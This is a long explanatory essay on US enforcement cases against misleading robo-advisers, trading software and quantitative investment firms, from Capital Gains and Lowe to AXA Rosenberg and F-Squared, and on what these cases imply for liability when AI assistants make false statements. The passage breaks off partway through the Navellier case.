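# Enforcement against misleading automated financial advice, and what it implies for liability when AI assistants say false things

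## What the law asks when software misleads a client

From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront, a California robo-adviser, told clients that it monitored all of their accounts for trades that could cost them a tax benefit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Wealthfront's software did not do this (*In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC*, 2018).

A robo-adviser is a firm that gives investment advice or manages portfolios mainly through software, with little or no human contact. Investment software has been on sale since the 1980s, first as trading programs on disk and later as online services that manage billions of dollars. For about forty years, regulators and courts have had to decide who is responsible when the software, or a firm's description of it, misleads a client. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer questions about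 money too, but nobody sells them as financial advisers, and they mostly fall outside the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not.

Three questions come up repeatedly in these cases. What must a regulator prove about the state of mind of the people involved? What could the firm have told its clients to stay within the law? Does responsibility fall on the company, the executive who approved the document, or whoever built the software? In Wealthfront's case, the SEC made no finding that anyone meant to deceive, and it proceeded only against the company.

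Wealthfront's mistake was a statement about the system: people at the firm wrote a white paper that wrongly described what the software did. A statement by the system is something the software tells the user, such as a buy signal or a chatbot's answer. A firm can check a white paper before it goes out, and every client reads the same text, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, usually without anyone at the company seeing it first. A statement can also be of both kinds. If a chatbot inside an investment app wrongly told a client that the firm watches all her accounts, the software would be making a false claim about itself.

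### Who is an adviser, and what an adviser owes

The main American statute is the *Investment Advisers Act of 1940*. It defines an investment adviser as any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them, either directly or "through publications or writings". Someone who regularly issues reports on securities for pay also counts. Its exclusions include lawyers, accountants and teachers whose advice is merely incidental to their profession. They also include the publisher of a genuine newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation", an exclusion that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

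The Act's definition of an investment adviser covers only advice about securities, such as stocks, bonds and fund shares, so advising someone on whether to pay off a credit card before saving for a holiday does not make anyone an investment adviser. An adviser must also be a "person", which the Act defines as a natural person or a company. Because a program is neither, the legal adviser is whoever is in the business of offering the program, however much of the advising it does.

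An adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in clients' interest and to disclose conflicts of interest fully and fairly. The Investment Advisers Act never defines this duty. Courts read it into section 206, the Act's antifraud section, and the SEC interpreted it in *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) as a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, which for an ordinary retail client means first asking about finances, experience and goals. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to remove conflicts or disclose them well enough that the client can give informed consent. The law firm Dechert, commenting on the draft, questioned whether there was enough legal authority for a duty of care.

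A client and adviser may narrow the job, for instance to a single financial plan for a one-off fee, but they cannot waive the adviser's fiduciary duty. The SEC considers a clause stating that the firm does not act as a fiduciary inconsistent with the Act, however sophisticated the client. It also considers that a clause purporting to release the adviser from claims a retail client cannot legally give up will almost always mislead that client. The SEC's interpretation applies in full to robo-advisers. It leaves open how far the Act governs "impersonal" advice, which does not purport to fit any particular person's needs. A program that sends the same buy signal to every customer may well be giving this kind of advice.

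### When carelessness is enough

Cases about misleading statements rely mainly on four provisions of the Act. The first three protect clients and prospective clients. The fourth, Section 207, protects the accuracy of advisers' SEC filings.

| Provision | What it forbids | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Section 206(1) | A "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" | Scienter: intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness |
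| Section 206(2) | A practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" | Negligence suffices |
| Section 206(4) | Deceptive practices, including those that SEC rules define | No scienter needed |
| Section 207 | Untrue statements or omissions of material facts in SEC filings | "Willfully" |

One rule the SEC wrote under section 206(4) prohibits publishing an advertisement with an untrue statement of a material fact. Another requires registered advisers to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations.

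A person can commit "fraud" by being careless, for reasons that go back to a case about a newsletter. Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, the firm bought shares in a company, recommended them to its readers as a long-term investment, and sold its own holding at a profit when the price rose a few days later. It didn't tell readers about these trades. The SEC asked for an injunction to make the firm disclose them. The lower courts refused because the SEC had shown neither an intent to injure clients nor an actual loss.

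In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963), the Supreme Court reversed. The Court accepted that fraud between strangers making a bargain had traditionally required intent, at least in a suit for damages. But courts had long required less where one party was a fiduciary, and Congress regarded advisers as fiduciaries. The Court also reasoned that an adviser with money at stake may slant the advice without noticing, so a rule requiring proof of a dishonest motive would miss much of what Congress was worried about. The firm argued that its advice was honest because it believed in the stocks it recommended. The Court considered this irrelevant because the secret practice itself operated as a fraud.

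The decision is narrower than its later reputation suggests. The SEC sought only disclosure, a mild remedy, and the Court noted that criminal prosecution or revoking an adviser's registration might raise other considerations. The Court also described the failure to disclose as purposeful in a footnote, so the case did not involve a merely careless adviser.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the clearer standard in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Steadman* (1992). Charles Steadman's mutual funds had gone 17 years without registering their shares with the states because a lawyer had wrongly advised them in a letter that they didn't need to. The SEC charged fraud, alleging that the funds had hidden the penalties they might owe. The court held that Section 206(1) requires an intent to deceive, because its wording matches a provision of another securities statute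 that the Supreme Court had already read that way. Extreme recklessness can take the place of intent, but only if the person knew of the danger of misleading people or the danger was so obvious that he must have known. Steadman was at most negligent, because he had relied on a formal legal opinion that the funds' auditor also accepted.

The D.C. Circuit stated that negligence is enough to violate section 206(2). It said so in a footnote citing *Capital Gains*, and both the Wealthfront order and the SEC's 2019 interpretation cite that footnote. The court also concluded that the SEC need not prove scienter under section 206(4), because words in its text such as "act" and "practice" direct attention to the effect on clients.

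*Steadman* also bears on who is responsible. The trial judge had held Steadman personally liable for aiding his company's breach of rules on client money, because he had admitted to "ultimate supervisory responsibility". The appeals court disagreed because aiding a violation of the securities laws requires some awareness of impropriety, and running the company does not prove that awareness.

### How much a firm has to disclose

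A firm must disclose only material facts, meaning those that reasonable investors would be substantially likely to care about. In *Steadman*, the SEC argued that any error above a penny a share in a mutual fund should automatically count as material. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because it could not imagine an investor caring whether a share was worth $99.54 or $99.53. The court was stricter about partial disclosure. The funds argued that it was enough to have told investors, for all 17 years, that their shares were not registered with the states. The court held that it was not, because the funds had never added that failing to register might be illegal and expensive.

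*The Robare Group, Ltd., et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019), another D.C. Circuit decision, is the fullest illustration. Over eight years, the brokerage Fidelity paid Robare, an adviser in Houston, about $400,000 when clients held certain funds on Fidelity's platform, which gave Robare a reason to prefer those funds. For years, Robare disclosed only that some of its people "may receive selling compensation" in its Form ADV, the document in which a US adviser describes its business, fees and conflicts to the regulator and to clients. Robare added the arrangement to the form in December 2011, after Fidelity threatened to stop paying. It still didn't say that only some of the funds earned it money, so clients could not tell how the payments might bias its advice. Robare added the formula and the rates in April 2014.

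The court upheld the SEC's finding that Robare's disclosures before April 2014 were inadequate. Clients needed to understand the source and nature of the conflict of interest. Robare argued that its disclosures were as good as the rest of the industry's, but the court answered that a whole industry can be careless. The SEC did not have to show that any client had lost money, and the SEC accepted that the evidence did not show the fees had influenced Robare's investment decisions. If the same approach holds for software, a general warning that a program may contain errors would do little to protect a firm that already knows of a particular error.

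### What "willfully" means

Section 207 applies only to someone who acts "willfully". The law firm A&O Shearman noted in *DC Circuit Clarifies "Willfulness"* that much of the SEC's power to impose sanctions also depends on a finding of willful conduct. This includes its power to censure an adviser or suspend its registration.

For decades the SEC had little trouble making that finding. The usual authority is the D.C. Circuit's *Wonsover v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2000). Jacob Wonsover, a broker at Paine Webber, sold 924,000 unregistered shares in a small company on behalf of nineteen supposed shareholders, some of whom did not exist. He argued that he could not have violated the law willfully without knowing that the sales were illegal. The court held that "willfully" in that context means intentionally doing the act that constitutes the violation, whether or not the broker knows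 he is breaking a rule. His firm's restricted-stock department had cleared the sales, but the court rejected that defense because a broker who relies on others to check does so at his own risk. The court added that he had ignored so many warning signs that he would have lost even under a stricter test.

Under that definition, almost any error in a disclosure form becomes willful, because people almost always file forms deliberately. The SEC made nearly this argument in *Robare*. The firm's two owners had deliberately worded and filed the Form ADV, and the SEC considered their good faith irrelevant. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument because section 207 forbids willfully omitting a material fact, which is different from willfully filing a form that turns out to omit one. The SEC therefore had to show that at least one of the owners meant to leave the information out, but it had already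 found them merely negligent, and the same conduct could not be both negligent and intentional.

The court assumed, without deciding, that the *Wonsover* definition applied, so the older reading remains available for other provisions. Kevin Aguirre (2020), in *Willfulness in a Post-Robare World*, argued that the older reading had worked in practice as a negligence standard, and that *Robare* might end at least twenty years of that practice. When he wrote, it was unclear how far later courts would take the decision. Under *Robare*, a careless falsehood about an algorithm in a Form ADV does not violate section 207, although it can violate section 206(2) if it misleads clients. The Wealthfront order, which the SEC issued four months before *Robare*, relied on the *Wonsover* definition to find a willful violation of section 207.

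### Settlements, judgments and the agencies behind them

Wealthfront settled without admitting or denying that finding or the others in the SEC's order. The firm offered terms, and the SEC accepted them and published the order. A footnote states that the findings do not bind any other person or entity, in that proceeding or any other. This limit is appropriate because no judge had tested the evidence or the SEC's reading of the statute, and no other firm had a say in the settlement. A settled order is good evidence of what the agency believes the law forbids, but another firm accused of the same thing can still argue that the agency is wrong.

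A court judgment can bind people who were not parties to it. When an appeals court interprets a statute, the trial courts below it must follow that interpretation, and a Supreme Court ruling on federal law binds every court in the country. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive. *Robare* matters outside the District of Columbia because advisers elsewhere can challenge SEC orders in the D.C. Circuit, as this Houston firm did. The case also shows how much the outcome can change when a firm contests the charges. An administrative law judge dismissed all of them, the SEC's commissioners overruled him and found violations of sections 206(2) and 207, and the court then threw out the section 207 finding.

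A firm's silence after it settles with the SEC does not mean it agrees with the allegations. From 1972 the SEC would not settle a case involving a sanction unless the other side promised not to deny the allegations in public. The agency dropped this policy effective 21 May 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *SEC rescinds 54-year-old no-deny settlement policy* (2026). It will also not enforce the promises in older settlements, and firms can still settle without admitting or denying anything, according to the law firm Troutman's *SEC Formally Rescinds 'No Deny' Settlement Policy* (2026).

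The SEC shares this field with several other agencies:

- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees US futures and derivatives markets and the people who give advice on them.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general US law against deceptive business practices.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises and supervises financial firms in the United Kingdom.
- The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) licenses financial firms in Australia and takes them to court.

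### False statements and lies

A statement is false if it does not match the facts, but it is a lie only if the speaker also believes it is false and intends to mislead. Section 206(1) requires something close to a lie, though extreme recklessness can be enough. Sections 206(2) and 206(4) require neither. Under *Capital Gains*, even an adviser who sincerely believes the advice can break the law because of what the advice leaves out.

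The distinction is useful for AI because people disagree about whether a language model believes anything. That disagreement would make it hard to apply a rule that based liability on the model's sincerity. A negligence rule avoids the problem because it bases liability on what the people at the company should have known and done.

AI honesty liability is the legal responsibility of a person or company for false or misleading statements that an AI system makes. The name is slightly misleading, since a company could be liable for an assistant's false answer even if no person or AI had lied. Unlike the statements this term covers, Wealthfront's white paper was a statement about an automated system, and a person could have corrected it before any client read it.

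## Courts treat trading software as advice, 1985 to 2000

Christopher Lowe ran an investment advisory firm that was registered with the SEC from 1974 to 1981. During those years he was convicted of misappropriating a client's money, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud on a client, and stealing from a bank. In May 1981 the SEC revoked the firm's registration and barred Lowe from working with any investment adviser. He kept publishing newsletters. The main one, which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, commented on the markets and named particular stocks to buy, sell or hold. The SEC sued to stop him, arguing that selling such a newsletter made him an investment adviser who had to register.

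In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in favour of Lowe, who published a stock newsletter. The Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers if their publication is "bona fide" and "of general and regular circulation". The Court read "bona fide" as "genuine", and as a description of the publication, so Lowe's criminal record did not count against him. It found the newsletter genuine because its commentary was disinterested. There was no evidence that Lowe traded in the stocks he recommended, and nobody alleged that he had printed anything false. Circulation was general because anyone could subscribe. Lowe had advertised two issues a month and produced only eight in 15 months, but the Court still considered circulation regular because it saw no sign that he had timed issues to market events. Bulletins sent out in response to market activity would not qualify for the exclusion.

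The Court's wider reason was that Congress in 1940 had mainly wanted to regulate a personal service. Advisers had told Congress about their close, confidential relationships with clients, and the Court saw a danger of fraud and overreaching in those relationships that it did not see in a newsletter on open sale. A publisher is presumptively outside the Act as long as its communications with subscribers stay "entirely impersonal". Lowe did not contest a lower court's ban on running a telephone hotline for personalised advice.

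A publisher outside the Act is also not subject to section 206, which applies only to investment advisers. The Court pointed out that the mail-fraud statute and the SEC's general antifraud rule can still be used against such a publisher. Both require scienter or something like it, so a publisher who is careless about the truth of a stock tip is not held to the negligence standard that applies to advisers.

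### The Recurrence program and its advertisements

Michael Schoeman, who argued Lowe's case in the Supreme Court, later relied on the decision to defend Anthony Vartuli, a seller of trading software. From 1989 Vartuli's company, AVCO Financial Corp., sold a system called Recurrence for trading futures on the Swiss franc, and later on the Japanese yen. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Traders put up only a fraction of the contract's value, so they can lose more than they invest.

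The first two versions of Recurrence were books, and customers had to watch the market and work out the signals. From 1993 AVCO sold it mainly as a program on disk, for up to $4,500. The customer loaded it onto a home computer and paid another company for a live feed of prices. When the program detected one of its patterns, it sounded an alert and displayed an instruction to buy or sell, with one price for cutting losses and another for taking profits. The customer then telephoned a broker and read out the order. Customers who could not watch a screen all day could choose from a list of "authorized brokers" who would follow the signals for them.

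AVCO's advertisements told buyers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing". One claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704 between January 1989 and May 1995. The figure came from simulated trades, but the advertisements did not say so.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. AVCO Financial Corp* (1998), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recorded that customers trading real money at three brokerages that followed the signals lost about $504,000 and paid about $282,000 more in commissions. At the brokerage with the largest losses, 38 percent of the trades made money, although AVCO had advertised a profit on more than 80 percent. AVCO's own trading account, which relied partly on Recurrence, lost $11,577. When customers complained, Vartuli admitted to some of them that the program had performed poorly or had glitches, but he kept making the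 same claims.

The CFTC sued AVCO, Vartuli and Michael Gent, a trained dentist who had developed the system. The trial judge found AVCO and Vartuli liable for fraud and for failing to register. They appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, which agreed that they had broken the law but gave partly different reasons. Its ruling, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), is the fullest American decision on trading software from this period.

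Vartuli argued that AVCO's claims had only helped to sell software, and so were not fraud "in connection with" futures contracts, which the main antifraud provision of the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute that governs futures trading, covered. The court rejected this because the program's whole purpose was to tell people which contracts to trade, so a false claim about its record was a false claim about every trade it directed. The charge also required scienter, and the evidence for it was strong. Vartuli had admitted under cross-examination that a reasonable investor would take the advertised profits to be real, and he did not dispute the finding of scienter on appeal.

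AVCO and Vartuli committed fraud through what they said about Recurrence. The Second Circuit stated expressly that the fraudulent advertising charge targeted the advertisements, not statements made by the program. The customers' losses mattered because they showed that the advertisements were false. Neither court treated an unprofitable "buy" signal as a false statement in itself. *Vartuli* therefore gives little help to someone who wants to hold a company liable for a wrong answer from its software.

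A CFTC rule requires anyone who presents an advisor's simulated results to print a set warning prominently beside them. AVCO's magazine advertisements had no warning. The packs it mailed out included one that followed the CFTC's text almost word for word, but it was on the order form, on a separate page from the profit figures. AVCO introduced it by describing its numbers as "Real Time Data" and saying that the CFTC required the disclaimer on all market literature. Customers testified that they thought the law required the warning but that it did not apply to Recurrence. The trial judge found their reading reasonable, and the Second Circuit agreed that AVCO had designed the warning to look like a formality.

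The same words would probably have satisfied the rule if they had been printed next to the figures and without the introduction. But Vartuli also told people who telephoned to ask about the figures that the results came from actual trading, and the printed words would not have cured that statement.

R&W Technical Services defended its simulations more seriously in *R & W Technical Services Ltd. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2000), which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, decided seven months before *Vartuli*. R&W had sold about 1,000 copies of a futures-trading program at roughly $2,500 each. It advertised seven years of "certified" profits, but the trades were all simulated. R&W argued that its results were reliable because it had recorded them as live prices came in, without the benefit of hindsight.

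The court answered that simulated trading costs almost nothing, so an unscrupulous seller can test any number of systems and market whichever does best. Choosing the winner afterwards reintroduces hindsight, even if every test used live prices. Nobody alleged that R&W had done this, but because it was possible, a reasonable investor would want to know that no real money had been at risk. The falsehood was therefore material, even though the CFTC had no evidence that any customer had lost money.

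The lack of proven losses did affect the penalty. The CFTC had fined R&W and its surviving principal $2.375 million, based on estimated gross revenue. The Fifth Circuit found this excessive and told the agency to recalculate the fine, starting from net profits and considering evidence of satisfied customers. One of the CFTC's own witnesses had made $60,000 in a year with the software. In AVCO's case, the trial judge first ordered the defendants to give up $4,148,572, their entire revenue from Recurrence, then cut the figure to $701,534, their net income from it. The CFTC appealed the reduction and lost. The judge also fined AVCO and Vartuli $5,000 each but ordered no compensation for trading losses, because the record did not show how much each customer had lost.

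Vartuli was liable alongside AVCO because he controlled the company and had written or approved the advertisements. Gent had built the software but was not liable for Vartuli's claims about it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that Gent worked 15 hours a day for $20,000 a year, had no say over marketing, and had complained when his name appeared in advertisements. Vartuli had also signed Gent's name to letters without permission.

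### Which sellers count as advisors

The Commodity Exchange Act defines a "commodity trading advisor" much like an investment adviser, but the definition concerns futures and expressly includes advice given through "electronic media". Vartuli argued that after *Lowe* only personalised advice should count. The Second Circuit disagreed because the two statutes treat publishers differently. Under the Investment Advisers Act, a publisher that prints only impersonal stock tips can still qualify for the exclusion. The Commodity Exchange Act excludes a publisher only if the advice is "solely incidental" to its business, so AVCO, whose business was giving advice, did not qualify.

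The Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion about R&W and added an argument from *Lowe* itself. The futures exclusion covers only material "of general and regular dissemination". The court said R&W's software was programmed to "speak" only when certain market conditions arose, so its recommendations, like a tipster's bulletins, were not regular. R&W had also advertised that it would sell only a limited number of copies, which undercut any claim to general dissemination. The Second Circuit adopted the point about timing. The Supreme Court declined to review *R&W*, according to *Office of the General Counsel*, the CFTC's summary of its fiscal 2000 litigation.

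The timing argument could matter outside futures, since the Investment Advisers Act's exclusion uses nearly the same words as the one in futures law. A program that sends stock alerts when prices move might fail the test that Lowe's newsletter passed, even if every customer gets the same alert. Neither appeals court had to decide that question, and regulators have only recently begun to consider how to classify general-purpose assistants.

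The courts disagreed about whether Recurrence gave personal advice. The trial judge thought it did, because the program reacted to the market through the day and gave exact prices, and AVCO's staff also advised individual customers by telephone. They told some callers not to trade in December, whatever the program signalled. The Second Circuit was less certain, because nobody at AVCO had tailored advice to a customer's needs, resources or experience. On this view, an instruction to buy now at a stated price can be very specific and still be impersonal. The Fifth Circuit thought R&W's program was in substance the same as faxing a daily report to subscribers. Both sellers were advisors under the Commodity Exchange Act whether or not their advice was personal.

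The Act's antifraud provision for commodity trading advisors was also hard to apply because it protects only a "client". The Second Circuit remarked that people would not ordinarily think of a software buyer as the seller's client, but it left the question open and told the trial judge to decide it only if Vartuli had raised it at trial. The Fifth Circuit also declined to answer, because R&W had not made the argument to the CFTC.

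Two months after *Vartuli*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled that subscribers can be "clients" in *Commodity Trend Service, Inc. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2000). Commodity Trend Service sold impersonal futures advice through publications, faxes and telephone messages. The court found the word "client" ambiguous because dictionaries give "customer" as one of its meanings and the Act lists subscriptions among an advisor's arrangements with clients. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the court accepted the CFTC's broad reading. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) but did not reopen earlier decisions that had relied on it. A court that has not yet ruled on whether a software buyer is a client would now have to interpret the word for itself.

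The Seventh Circuit limited the CFTC in two other ways. It held that an impersonal advisor has no fiduciary duty under the Commodity Exchange Act, so the advisor does not have to put its customers' interests first, though it still may not defraud them. The court also read the Act's main antifraud provision, as it then stood, to cover only brokers and others who act on a customer's behalf. The Second and Fifth Circuits had applied that provision to software sellers. Under the Seventh Circuit's reading, AVCO would probably have escaped the first fraud charge, but not the charge of fraud as an advisor.

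### When a signal is protected speech

AVCO had also failed to register with the CFTC. This charge did not depend on any lie, so the Second Circuit had to consider whether the First Amendment, which guarantees free expression, protected the program's output. Requiring people to get a licence before they speak is a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely allow. The court saw no reason to treat words on a screen differently from words on paper. The signals did more than propose a sale, so the court also doubted that they were commercial speech, a category that includes advertising and receives weaker protection.

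The Second Circuit nevertheless held that AVCO could be punished for not registering, because Recurrence as AVCO sold it was not protected speech. The advertisements had promised a system that required no interpretation, so the customer was supposed to sell when the screen showed "sell". The signals were meant to cause action "without the intercession of the mind or the will" of the recipient. The court viewed the customer as only a conduit, as if AVCO had wired the program directly to an order system. The usual reasons for protecting speech, such as the search for truth and personal autonomy, did not apply to words used this way.

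The court's reasoning rested on AVCO's marketing, not on the code or the wording of the signals. The court accepted that some buyers had doubtless used Recurrence only as a source of information and advice, and that for them the signals "may well have been" protected speech. The government could still require AVCO to register for the rest of its business. But the trial judge had barred AVCO and Vartuli from acting as commodity trading advisors at all unless they registered, which would have stopped them from publishing the same program as academic commentary on the markets. Because of the speech concern, the Second Circuit ordered him to limit the ban to systems for automatic trading.

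It is unclear whether courts can rely much on this distinction. A customer who obeys a signal has still chosen to obey it, and patients often follow a doctor's orders without question. The court anticipated this problem. It named doctors, military officers and religious leaders as people who give instructions, and warned that any similar case would need its own careful analysis. Only two of the three judges joined this part of the opinion. The third, Judge Van Graafeiland, agreed with the result but thought the court should have avoided the constitutional questions.

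A year earlier, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had used a different test in *Taucher v. Born* (1999). The plaintiffs published newsletters, manuals and software about futures. One of them, Stephen Briese, had written CrossCurrent, a program that produced buy and sell signals for currency trades, but had stopped selling it for fear of breaking the registration rule. Registration cost only $100 a year, but it opened a publisher's records to inspection, and the CFTC could refuse anyone it thought lacked honesty or financial responsibility. Advising without registration could lead to five years in prison.

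The judge took his test from Justice White's separate opinion in *Lowe*, which two other justices had joined. White thought the government could license people who take charge of a client's affairs and exercise judgment in light of that client's needs. Without that personal connection, in his view, a licensing rule regulates speech. The *Taucher* publishers sold every customer the same product, gave no individual advice about particular trades, and left customers to interpret the output. The judge therefore held that requiring them to register was unconstitutional. He distinguished AVCO because it had offered telephone advice and authorised brokers.

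The test in *Taucher* depends on what the advisor knows and does about a particular customer, while the test in *Vartuli* depends on what the seller expects the customer to do with the output. The two tests can give opposite results. If a program gives everyone the same signals and its seller insists that customers follow them, its output could be protected speech under *Taucher* but not under *Vartuli*. If a program collects details of a user's savings and debts, explains several options and leaves the choice to her, *Vartuli* suggests that its words are speech, but White's test might still allow the government to license the company behind it. Courts did not have to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech until the 2020s.

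The CFTC resolved much of the practical dispute in 2000 by exempting advisors from registration if they give only impersonal advice and do not direct clients' accounts. The CFTC's *Brief for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in Opposition*, which urged the Supreme Court not to hear R&W's appeal, indicated that R&W would qualify. The antifraud provisions still apply to exempt advisors, so a seller of impersonal trading software may be liable for deceiving its customers even if it does not have to register.

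Commodity Trend Service argued that a company that publishes so much will inevitably make some mistakes, and that the First Amendment protects it from punishment unless it acted with scienter. The Seventh Circuit disagreed. The provision on fraud by commodity trading advisors, like section 206 of the Investment Advisers Act, has one part that requires scienter and another that requires only negligence. The court upheld both, and its reasoning covered the company's publications as well as its advertisements. It accepted the negligence standard for publications because that part of the law was narrow and aimed at deceptive statements of fact, but it warned that punishing opinions or beliefs would raise more serious constitutional problems. A publisher could therefore be liable for carelessly misreporting yesterday's closing price, but would have a stronger defence if it wrongly predicted tomorrow's.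 The court did not say whether a bare instruction to "buy" would count as a statement of fact or an opinion.

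## Firms that hid flaws in their investment models, 2007 to 2025

AVCO's customers ran Recurrence on their own computers and could see when its signals failed. Clients of a quantitative investment manager, a firm that picks investments mainly by computer model, never see the model. They know only what the firm tells them about it and what their account is worth. If the account does badly, they can't tell whether the cause is a fault in the code or a bad year in the markets.

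### The coding error at AXA Rosenberg

Barr Rosenberg pioneered quantitative investing. His firm, AXA Rosenberg of Orinda, California, managed money for institutions with a system he had designed, which made decisions largely without human involvement. One part evaluated companies by their earnings and price. A second, the risk model, estimated each stock's own risk and the risk from factors it shared with other stocks, such as industry or country. A third, the optimizer, balanced the results of the first two and recommended a portfolio.

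In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimizer. Some components of the risk model sent numbers as decimals and others sent percentages. The optimizer had to convert the decimals to percentages, but the programmers' code failed to do this, so a risk of 5 percent, sent as 0.05, could be treated as 0.05 percent. As a result, the optimizer gave too little weight to the risks that stocks shared, and some clients ended up with too much money in certain industries.

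The error in the risk model went unnoticed for two years. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), a settled order, an employee saw unexpected results in June 2009 while comparing the model with its planned replacement. He told Rosenberg about the error later that month and argued for fixing it immediately. Rosenberg decided the fix could wait for the new model and ordered the employees who knew about the error to keep quiet. When the employee who had found it asked whether to tell the global chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no. Rosenberg never had anyone properly estimate what the error was costing clients.

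Clients were already complaining about poor returns. The firm's staff blamed market volatility and told them the risk controls were working. At a board meeting in early October, a director asked Rosenberg about the model's performance, and he said he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. By then the investment committee had approved changes that repaired the US portfolios, though some of its members did not know the changes corrected an error. The firm repaired the rest by early November. That month, an employee felt compelled to tell the chief executive about the error. The firm told the SEC about it on 31 March 2010, the day the agency's examiners arrived at its offices, and told clients two weeks later.

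The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. Three AXA Rosenberg companies settled fraud charges in February 2011 by repaying that sum and paying a $25 million penalty, according to *Barr Rosenberg Research Center LLC*, an entry in NYU SEED's database of SEC cases. The SEC found that Rosenberg had willfully violated sections 206(1) and 206(2), fined him $2.5 million and barred him from the industry. He settled that September without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2012) later announced that it had not charged a former senior executive, whose "substantial cooperation" it credited.

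The model contained an error from April 2007, but the SEC based its case against Rosenberg on what he did from June 2009, when he ordered others to keep quiet about the error and delayed fixing it. The programmers' mistake might have supported a charge of carelessness against the firm, but it could not have shown that Rosenberg meant to deceive. The $217 million repayment was broader than his violations because it covered losses from the error itself, apparently including those from before anyone knew about it.

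Most of the staff who reassured clients probably believed what they said, because few people at the firm knew about the error before September 2009. The SEC linked their false statements to Rosenberg through his order to keep quiet. The duty to disclose the error continued after the code was repaired. For five months after the last repair, clients still had the wrong explanation for their losses.

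### F-Squared's seven-year record

A back-test applies an investment rule to past prices and calculates what the rule would have earned. It is an ordinary research tool, but presenting the result as a record of real trading is misleading. F-Squared Investments, an adviser in Wellesley, Massachusetts, did this for five years.

F-Squared's AlphaSector strategy used an algorithm to decide whether to hold each of nine exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares), each covering one American industry. F-Squared created the strategy in 2008 but advertised that investors' money had been managed according to it since April 2001. From late 2009, the firm also advertised that the returns were "not backtested". By June 2014, about $28.5 billion was invested according to AlphaSector.

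Howard Present, F-Squared's co-founder and chief executive, built the record from signals that a college intern had sent him. The intern worked for a wealth manager who, according to Present, claimed to have used a similar strategy for clients. Present had an employee join three sets of the intern's hypothetical signals end to end, each covering a different period. Present and the firm then tried several ways of turning the signals into a portfolio before he chose the rules. This came close to the practice of testing many systems and advertising the one that performed best, which had worried the Fifth Circuit in *R&W*.

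The employee also made a mistake. The signals detected price movements that had already happened, but the employee applied each one a week early, so the model bought just before prices rose and sold just before they fell. The SEC's *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014) gives the effect on an imaginary $100,000 invested from April 2001 to August 2008:

| Investment | Final value |
|---|---|
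| S&P 500, an index of large American companies | $128,000 |
| AlphaSector, back-tested with correct timing | $138,000 |
| AlphaSector, as F-Squared advertised it | $235,000 |

About nine-tenths of AlphaSector's advertised lead over the index came from the timing mistake.

The SEC found that the employee noticed the mistake by late September 2008 and alerted Present. The SEC (2014) was more cautious when it announced a separate complaint against Present, alleging that the employee "tried to explain this possible calculation error" to him. Present had other warnings. He repeatedly asked the wealth manager for records of real trades and never received any. In 2012 he learned that the former intern had been 14 years old in 2001. In July 2013 the company supplying the signals told him that it could not reproduce the advertised results. F-Squared removed the results from its website that September.

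The SEC concluded that F-Squared had been "at least reckless", which was enough for a violation of section 206(1) even if Present had persuaded himself that the record was real. The SEC also found violations of sections 206(2), 206(4) and 207. F-Squared admitted the facts and acknowledged breaking the law, which few firms do when they settle. It paid a $5 million penalty and $30 million in disgorgement, which takes away the profits of a violation. Present fought the SEC in court and lost a jury trial in 2017.

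Other advisers had repeated F-Squared's claims to their own clients. Virtus, whose AlphaSector funds grew from $191 million to about $11.5 billion in four years, settled charges under sections 206(2) and 206(4), neither of which requires proof of intent or recklessness. It paid $13.4 million in disgorgement and a $2 million penalty, according to the SEC's *Mutual Fund Adviser Advertised False Performance Claims*. A smaller firm, Cantella, repeated the claims without obtaining enough documents to support them and paid $100,000 for violating section 206(4) and a record-keeping rule, the SEC reported. All three firms made much the same false claim, but the SEC charged only F-Squared, which had made up the record, with recklessness.

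### Navellier's emails

The SEC brought cases against twenty advisers that had marketed AlphaSector. Only Louis Navellier and his firm refused to settle. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, decided their appeal in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Navellier & Associates, Inc.* (2024).

Before Navellier's firm licensed AlphaSector in October 2009, its compliance chief asked Present for trade confirmations, which would prove that real trades had taken place. Present said a confidentiality agreement prevented him from sharing them. He instead supplied a spreadsheet and a letter from NASDAQ, which had calculated an index from F-Squared's own data. The compliance chief recorded that F-Squared would not show him its calculations but recommended the strategy anyway.

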